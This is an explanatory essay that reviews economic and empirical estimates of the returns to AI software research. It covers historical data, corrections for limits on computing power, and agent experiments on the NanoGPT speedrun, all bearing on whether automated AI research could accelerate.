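Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. It can be seconds when an AI system improves the software tools around it, months when developers improve the initial training of a new model, and decades when engineers replace a technology for making chips. He expects the fastest feedback loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

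If each round doubles software quality and no round can take less than three months, quality grows at most sixteenfold a year. Progress might accelerate while the rounds get shorter, but once they reach three months, quality grows exponentially at that rate. Ord finds this more plausible than runaway growth. For progress to keep accelerating after the rounds stop getting shorter, each round would have to bring a larger proportional gain than the last.

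Burtsev shows that a delay affects the speed of acceleration but not the threshold for it. He compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. In the standard model these two effects are λ and β, so his ratio equals r, or w × r when experimental compute is constant. Progress can accelerate if the ratio exceeds 1, however long the delay. But if the ratio is R and the delay is τ, the growth rate can rise at a rate of at most

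ln(R)/τ

which means that it can multiply by at most R in each round.

With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use and rounds of three months, a tenfold speed-up would take at least seven rounds, or 21 months. Their calculation, which has no delay, gives 17 months. At a ratio of 1.1, the same speed-up would take at least 24 rounds, or six years. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so rounds might become shorter. Forecasting how fast AI will improve therefore requires an estimate of the generation time, which isn't needed to estimate whether the returns exceed 1.

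### A common target

A suitable quantity to estimate from all the evidence is the fixed-compute returns at the onset of full automation, when AI systems can first do every task in AI research. This is the number of times running efficiency doubles, from that point, when cumulative research labour doubles and experimental compute stays constant. It determines whether the first efficiency doublings after the onset get shorter, but not how long any acceleration lasts.

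Nobody can observe this moment yet, just as nobody could observe the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide that defines climate sensitivity. Researchers have to convert what they can observe. For an estimate of r that treats labour and compute as one combined input, the conversion is

target = r × w × m × p

where w is labour's share at the onset of automation, m converts the measured output into numbers of AI researchers, and p is the λ of an automated workforce divided by the λ of the human workforce in the data. As a made-up example, take an r of 1.6. A labour share of 50% reduces it to 0.8, an m of 1.5 raises it to 1.2, and a p of 0.8 lowers it to 0.96. Each correction moves the estimate across the threshold.

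Different kinds of evidence need different corrections:

| Feature of the estimate | Correction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measures input by research spending, or by papers as a proxy for all inputs | Multiply by labour's share (w) | Lower |
| Measures input by staff numbers alone | Remove progress due to growing experimental compute | Lower, and by more than w if compute grew faster than staff |
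| Counts only one company's inputs | Add the outside research it relied on | Higher if outside research grew more slowly |
| Measures output by training efficiency | Convert to numbers of AI researchers (m) | Unknown |
| Covers only gains in initial training | Add gains from later training and software tools | Higher |
| Includes methods that work well only in large training runs | Remove gains that depended on growing compute | Lower |
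| Uses data on human researchers | Adjust λ for a much larger, automated workforce (p) | Lower, unless AI systems coordinate much better |
| Uses speed-ups from partly automated research | Remove gains from AI systems taking over more tasks | Lower, because these gains end at full automation |

Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is already close to the target quantity. Converting Ord's r, the exponent 1 + λ − β, to that quantity also requires knowing λ or β.

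Several kinds of evidence need the same corrections, so their errors can be correlated even if the underlying data are independent. If researchers overestimate labour's share, for example, every estimate they multiply by it will be too high. A combined calculation should therefore use the same value of w for all these estimates in each random draw, as the climate team did with the forcing from carbon dioxide. The corrections also add uncertainty that collecting more historical estimates of r would not reduce. If w, m and p were each independently uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, their product would be uncertain by a factor of 2.

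## What does the historical record of research say about the returns?

Most estimates of r come from the record of human research. The simplest method assumes steady growth, so that r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input:

r = g_A / g_E

In computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, training efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. The number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Training efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times (13/9) for each doubling of researchers.

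The method needs only two averages, but it is exact only if software quality grows at a constant rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive an equation for how the growth rate changes when it is not constant. Rearranged, it becomes

r = g_A / g_E + h / (β g_E)

where h is the proportional change in g_A per year. If progress is slowing, h is negative and the simple ratio is too high, because researchers are using up easy ideas faster than the growth in their numbers can make up for. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is too low.

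### Economies, chips and algorithms

The best-known estimate outside AI comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared US productivity, the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, with the number of researchers. They inferred the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Erdil and colleagues report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, and research input by 5.15%. The ratio of these growth rates is 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. At 0.32, cumulative research has to grow almost ninefold for productivity to double.

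Erdil and colleagues refitted the data with a model that allows for random variation and got 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. That precision depends on assuming that research raises productivity at all, because any two rising series have a ratio of growth rates, whether or not one drives the other. The research and productivity series rose so steadily together (their correlation is 0.97) that 67 years of data contained only about as much information for separating λ from β as three unrelated years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research, measured this way, had no effect.

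Matching research input to output is also difficult. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had contributed to it, and they did not know how to count all the relevant work. They reported only the cases they felt most confident about.

Technologies closer to AI have much higher estimated returns. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They say both values may be somewhat too high. They calculate an r of about 4 for algorithms of all kinds, based on annual growth of 28% in the median algorithm class's efficiency on large problems and around 7% in the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates.

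Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the figure for algorithms. Most programmers do not design algorithms. Also, nearly half of the classes hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of classes could put the median, and therefore r, near zero.

The estimates for other technologies run from about 0.25 to 7, so they rule out very little for AI unless we have reason to think AI research resembles one of these technologies more than the others.

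### Chess and other older software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent savings in computing time. This gave them 255 measurements of software quality between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on a shared platform for trying out proposed changes.

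Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is about 2.4. Fitting the research model to the whole series gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. By the equation above, the gap between 2.4 and 0.83 corresponds to a growth rate that falls by about 17% a year. In the fitted model, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency.

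Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other software because the data are better. The estimate measures running efficiency rather than training efficiency, and the number of tests is closer to a measure of experimental compute than of labour. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so the fit could overstate or understate the effect of effort. The estimate of 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the chess data do not rule out accelerating returns.

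For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of software quality. They measured input by counting the authors who published on each subject. SAT solvers, in the table below, are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to meet a goal within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery plan.

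| Field | Period | Quality doubles every | Authors double every | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

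The last two columns come from a Bayesian calculation with a very broad prior for r, which had a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.03 to 37. A single growth rate narrowed the range for computer vision to a factor of three. Much of that narrowing comes from the model, because the prior makes steady growth in both quality and input the typical case. The same assumption is why the medians for the two AI fields are close to the simple ratios.

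A single average can't show whether progress was slowing, as it was in chess. If the simple ratio overstated r for computer vision by the same factor as for Stockfish, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.4. The data also do little to constrain λ and β separately. For computer vision, the 90% range for λ is 0.3 to 6. Chan and colleagues took their λ of 1.40 from fits of the same kind, so the speed of the acceleration in their example depends heavily on the prior.

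The outputs in the table differ in kind and quality. The computer vision figure measures training efficiency, while the reinforcement learning figure measures how little data, rather than computing power, a system needs to learn. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, which they assumed had doubled every two years.

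Later models often drop these distinctions. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a single return of about 1.25 for software. This value comes from Erdil and colleagues, whose central estimates range from 0.83 to 3.54.

### Forethought's adjustments

Eth and Davidson started from the same estimates and gave most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They argued that the true value of r for AI was probably higher, for two reasons. Developers also improve systems after the initial training, for example by training them further on particular tasks or giving them better tools. New software also lets AI systems do new things, which measures of efficiency do not fully capture. Each might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was a range of about 1 to 4.

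They support the first adjustment with an informal estimate by Anthropic that the gains from work after initial training are equivalent to 3 times more computing power a year, similar to the 2.8 times from better training algorithms. If the two gains multiply, the growth rate of software quality roughly doubles. But r doubles only if the research effort behind the combined gains grew no faster than the effort already counted. Work on improving trained language models is fairly new, so effort on it may have grown faster from a low base.

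Davidson and Tom Houlden, in their August 2025 paper for Forethought, made a longer series of adjustments, some of them downward.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also makes systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
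| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, for which they could find new and easy improvements | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before full automation, as software gets closer to its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling for capability is the largest adjustment and among the least certain. It is the conversion from training efficiency to numbers of AI researchers, called m earlier. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a value of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If the other adjustments were kept in proportion, the final median would be about 1.0 with a value of 1.7, and 1.5 with a value of 2.5.

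The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to improvements that work only on larger hardware. The two measurements also cover different periods, 2012–2022 and 2012–2019, which may explain some of the difference.

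The last adjustment assumes that r is already declining towards zero before full automation. If software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, three orders of magnitude of progress would lower r from 1.7 to about 1.2.

They then set the bounds at a third of the median and three times it, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They did not derive this width from a statistical calculation. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so values between 0.5 and 1 are as likely as values between 1 and 2. This gives a 58% probability that r exceeds 1.

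As a check, Davidson and Houlden repeated the estimate for running efficiency alone, which avoids converting capability into numbers of researchers. They lowered the 1.4 to about 1 because gains in training efficiency do not fully carry over to running efficiency. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 because developers have other ways to reduce the compute that finished systems use, such as training a small model to imitate a large one. They call this range broadly consistent with their median of 1.2.

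The two results are not comparable, however, because the check leaves out the three downward adjustments in the table, which together multiply r by about 0.3. Applying them in full to the check would give 0.3 to 0.6, although some might be smaller for running efficiency.

### Estimates from published papers

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues to three fields of AI, including language models. They measured research input by the number of papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Counting papers instead of authors gives more weight to productive researchers. For language models, they counted papers on both deep learning and natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

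Their 90% range for r is 0.73 to 2.09 in computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 in reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 in language models. The first two ranges are somewhat lower than those of Erdil and colleagues. The central values are above 1 in all three fields, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That range reflects only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that papers are a poor measure of effort.

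One problem with counting papers is that ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers that originated largely in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the work that produced those shortcuts. Adding every computer vision paper would include much research that never helped language models, and nobody knows exactly which papers to count.

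The choice matters because a narrow field usually grows faster than the wider research community around it. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new field starts from a low base. If the number of researchers who contributed to computer vision doubled every 26 months instead of every 13, the simple ratio would be 2.9.

Paper counts also leave out people who train AI models at companies without publishing. If that workforce grew faster than the number of papers, research input grew faster than the paper counts did, and the estimate of r is too high. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reliable estimate of the size of either.

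For output, Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for each field and assumed constant progress. They think the evidence for that assumption is weak. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the simple ratio understates r, unless the speedup came from uncounted research input, such as work by AI systems.

### An estimate from one company's inputs

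Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. They express growth as continuous annual rates, so a rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling each year (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

| Quantity | Continuous annual rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software quality | 1.1 | 3.0× |
| Computing power | 1.3 | 3.7× |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3× |

To combine the two inputs, they weighted each one by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, which gives computing power a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises this to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%. The growth rate of total research input is then

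g_E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The spending shares have little effect on this result because staff and computing power grew at fairly similar rates. With a compute share of 59%, r is 0.99, and with 75% it is 0.93. The shares have a much larger effect on the fixed-compute returns, which in the simplest case would be a third of r.

Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation with rounder numbers. They assumed that research input at leading companies triples every year, because staff grows two to three times and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times. Software quality also triples in their calculation, so r is exactly 1. They left out the AI systems that now help with research because they had no data on what companies spend running them. Including this fast-growing input would lower r for recent years.

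The estimate from OpenAI leaves out research at universities and other companies, so it is probably too low. If, hypothetically, outside research accounted for half of the effective input and grew at a continuous rate of 0.5, total input would have grown at about 0.83, and r would be 1.3. Ho and Whitfill say the correction might be small because methods developed at universities may not work at the scale of the largest AI models.

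### How fast does AI software improve?

The calculation for OpenAI is much more sensitive to the growth rate of software quality. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this rate, which differ in what they cover. The table shows the value of r that each estimate gives if research input grows at Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.15.

| Estimate of progress | Yearly gain | Continuous rate | Resulting r |
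|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Initial training, largest scale (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Initial training (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3× | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| All software (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) | 3.5× | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| All software (Ho, 2026) | 10× | 2.30 | 2.00 |

With these inputs, r exceeds 1 if software quality grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, so the estimate of 3-fold growth puts r slightly below 1 and the estimate of 3.5-fold puts it slightly above. Using the highest estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, doubles the calculated returns.

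The estimates vary partly because they cover different things. The rates of 3.5 and 10 times cover all the software behind an AI system, so they are closer to the full definition of software quality than rates for initial training alone. But they imply values of r that differ by almost a factor of two, so coverage is not the only source of disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, and any estimate of recent progress in training efficiency depends on those computing power estimates.

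The threefold rate comes from an analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range alone corresponds to values of r from about 0.5 to 1.4, so even this single estimate doesn't settle whether r is above 1. The analysis also ends just after the OpenAI data begins. If research input grew more slowly in earlier years, dividing the earlier progress by the later input growth makes r too low.

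A different difficulty is that the rates from Gundlach and colleagues depend on how much computing power a training run uses. Many improvements have saved far more in large runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute also grows. The historical record would then show rapid software progress, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not continue it for long.

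A less pessimistic explanation is that developers may have concentrated on methods for large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that use those chips more efficiently, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, past progress at a fixed scale could understate what automated researchers would achieve, because few people with the resources of a leading company have tried to make small training runs more efficient.

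## How much does limited computing power lower the returns?

The historical estimates of r for AI come from years when developers kept buying more chips. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have no extra computing power for testing ideas or for training larger models that take advantage of them. Most of the debate is about the limit on experiments, but the limit on training may matter just as much.

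### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a team has ten researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, then hires ten more researchers without buying more chips. If the new researchers can replace experiments with thought, for instance by spotting bad ideas before anyone tests them, the team gets much more done, and labour and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs its own experiment, the new researchers mostly wait for chips, and labour and compute are complements.

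Economists often describe both cases with one formula, the CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

E = [(1 − w) K^((s−1)/s) + w L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here K (experimental compute) and L (labour) are set to 1 at today's levels, w is labour's share today, and s is the elasticity of substitution. The inputs are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As s approaches 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas formula.

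If s is below 1 and compute stays fixed, effort has a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and E approaches (1 − w)^(s/(s−1)). The table shows how much this matters if labour's share today is one third and r is 1.9.

| Elasticity (s) | Effort after labour doubles | Effort after labour grows thousandfold | Ceiling on effort | Fixed-compute returns after thousandfold growth |
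|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 126 | None | 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.26 | 10 | None | 0.63 |
| 0.83 | 1.25 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.71 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.001 |

When labour doubles, the rows differ little. When it increases a thousandfold, as it would if full automation turned a workforce of thousands into the equivalent of millions, effort ranges from 1.5 to 126 times today's level. We can therefore learn little from data on ordinary staffing changes about what would happen after automation.

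### A discount of two thirds

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use the Cobb–Douglas case as a baseline. Judging by OpenAI's spending, compute is about two thirds of research input, so the returns with compute held fixed are one third of r. This lowers their central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The estimate based on OpenAI's own staff and chips falls from 0.96 to 0.32.

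The top of the 90% range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, so only the very top of the range stays above 1. The central estimate would stay above 1 only if labour's share exceeded 53%, but in Ho and Whitfill's figures it is between 25% and 41%. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem much less, multiplying their estimate by 0.75.

The discount uses each input's share of spending to estimate how much that input contributes. This works if companies divide their budgets so well that moving a dollar from chips to salaries would gain nothing. If they do not, Cunningham and colleagues point out, the shares reflect only what companies believe each input is worth.

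If labour and compute are stronger complements than in the Cobb–Douglas case, the discount grows as AI labour becomes abundant. With an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would still raise research effort to about four times today's level. Automation could therefore bring a large one-time speed-up even if progress slowed afterwards.

### What companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace one with the other should have shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

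ln(K/L) = s × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. They got an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes, and the discount would fade as AI labour grew.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 after allowing for errors in the data). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

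Both results reflect the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Because a unit of compute kept getting cheaper, that growing share suggests that companies were using compute in place of labour. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. When the price is measured per experiment, the same growing share suggests that companies could not do without compute.

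Which of the two results holds depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. The limit from computing power disappears only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that are ever smaller relative to those models. If a test with a thousandth of a leading model's compute is always enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests as it could at full scale, but each test still needs more compute as leading models grow.

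The data cannot settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed, although the definitions may differ.

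The estimate for raw compute is also unstable. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute mild complements. They also note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result. But they had set research compute at a fixed fraction of training compute, so adding training compute was bound to explain most of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

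### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute start with equal shares, those values would cap software progress at roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and is doubtful about one below 30, because an enormous AI workforce could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process. His best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1.

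The caps depend on labour's share as well as on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.83, the cap is 32 if labour's share is 50% but only 7.6 if it is one third. If a cap below 10 is implausible, then either the elasticity is higher than 0.83 or chips matter less than their share of spending suggests.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Many cover short periods, and companies find better uses for extra workers when they have longer to reorganise. Automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one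 instead of its median one.

Davidson also argues that the input that matters is the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, and better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of software quality doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, labour's share would stop falling and the ceiling would disappear, even if the inputs were strong complements.

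Better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must hit a ceiling, but it does not remove the two-thirds discount from an estimate based on staff and chips, like the one for OpenAI. Algorithms were already improving in this way during the years that estimate covers, so the measured r includes the benefit, and adding it separately would count it twice.

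Experiments that use less computing power would not help if researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models, because those models keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such tests the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these tests were essential, progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

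If the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, Forethought expects compute to make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This holds better for the speed of research than for the returns. With equal starting shares and an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise effort tenfold, compared with 32-fold in the Cobb–Douglas case. But labour's share would already have fallen from 50% to 20%, cutting the fixed-compute returns by 60%.

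### Progress that depends on training compute

The estimate that language-model software improves threefold a year implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method for tracking word order.

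Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of language network, saved a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for advances the team did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

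To explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Transformers of up to 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, replacing a Transformer's early components with modern ones reduced the computing power needed by about the same proportion at every size tested.

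Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that depends on scale. Developers used to follow a rule that put too much of a growing training budget into larger models and too little into more data. Correcting this reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7 at the training scale of 2023, according to a calculation from published formulas.

At that scale, the team's total is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In training runs of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the size, the total is about 20-fold. A developer whose training runs had stayed that small would have got 4.3 doublings of efficiency from the same inventions that gave the leading developers 11.7.

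These totals extrapolate far beyond the models that the team trained. The two changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers made the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers 25% larger or smaller. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow that difference. The experiments also leave out progress since 2023, including reasoning models.

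#### Why this inflates historical estimates

Researchers cannot observe software quality directly. They usually assume that a model's capability C is software quality times training compute, C = A × T, and calculate A as C/T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If A is 16 and T is 4, capability is 16, and dividing by T gives an apparent software quality of 4. If the developer doubles T to 8, capability rises to 64 and apparent software quality doubles to 8, although nobody has improved the algorithms. If researchers then double A to 32 while T stays at 8, capability does not change.

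An estimate of r based on such data would be too high. If training compute and research input both tripled every year, and A stayed above T, apparent software quality would also triple every year. Researchers would calculate an r of 1, even though better algorithms would bring no gain once training compute stopped growing.

The Transformer is a milder example. Its advantage over LSTMs grew from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 to at least 352-fold at the scale of 2023 because developers trained larger models. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the point of comparison. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern design would seem to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

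It is uncertain how much this should lower r. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 9/16 to account for a similar effect, the loss of ever larger hardware. The comparison with very small training runs would give a factor of 0.37 (4.3/11.7), but that probably lowers r too much, because automated researchers would start with today's large training runs, where scale-dependent inventions are already valuable. They could also look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute.

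Scale dependence also weakens the case for small experiments, because an improvement that helps mainly in large training runs may look unremarkable in a small test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale tend to need the most compute to find and validate. One exception is Muon, an optimiser that came out of a contest to train a tiny language model as quickly as possible and has since been used to train a model with a trillion parameters.

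### How quickly do AI agents run out of improvements?

That contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, began in May 2024. Training the model to a fixed standard on eight chips took 45 minutes then, and participants have since cut that to less than two minutes. METR (2026) used the contest to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It drew on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. METR concluded that each 1% of recent speed-up had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

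Computing power hardly seems to have limited these contributors. They set 25 of the 82 records, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. For a sample of six records, they reported an average of 24 hours' work each. At that rate, their labour on all 25 would have been worth about $90,000, so compute was less than a tenth of the cost. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a training run in this contest takes under two minutes, while testing an idea on a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

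The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while participants cut the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. This implies a β close to zero, which would make r extremely high, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Earlier gains had cost only about $200 per 1%, mostly because participants were borrowing other people's ideas.

METR then had six AI models work on the March 2026 record as autonomous agents, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 for each run. It calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, which is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same speed-up. Above that budget, people would achieve a larger speed-up than the agent for the same money. Two older models made no real progress, and the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon, sped up training by about 1.5%, largely by adjusting existing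 settings.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, while the human contributors spent nearly all their resources on labour. METR thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful testing, so the difference may be weak evidence of what agents need. Still, compute's share of the cost seems to depend on how researchers organise the work as well as on the problem.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people need $1,000 for a 1% gain, the horizon for Opus 4.8 shrinks from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it grows to $14,400. Developers have released stronger models since, so the dollar amounts are already out of date.

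#### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. They express this as

improvements left = q e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − q) e^(−bY)

where q is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, X is spending on agents, Y is spending on people, and a and b are the rates at which agents and people find improvements. If q is 30%, no amount of spending on agents alone can find the other 70%. A company should therefore start with agents and switch to people once the easy improvements become scarce.

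A more capable generation of agents raises q and brings another jump, followed by another slowdown. Frequent releases may make these jumps look like smooth progress. Progress sustains itself only if each generation, without human help, improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are slightly too hard for current agents.

The standard research model describes the state of software with a single number, A, so it cannot distinguish between two equally efficient programs when agents have used up the easy improvements in only one of them. An estimate of r from the first weeks of a new agent's work, when easy improvements remain, could therefore be much too high.

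The model is less informative about the returns after full automation. By definition, AI systems could then do every research task, so q would be 1 and the limit on the agents' reach would disappear. There would also be no expenditure horizon, because people would not become the better choice at any budget. Cunningham and Shetty leave limited compute out of their model, although they acknowledge that it may also hold agents back.

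### Varying the computing power directly

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would avoid many of these problems by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed trials that randomise both labour and compute among the data they would like AI companies to produce. Such trials would be expensive, but companies could reduce the cost by using AI agents in place of human researchers.

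METR informally observed that agents given four machines instead of one spent less time waiting for results and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. It did not measure how much the extra machines improved the results.

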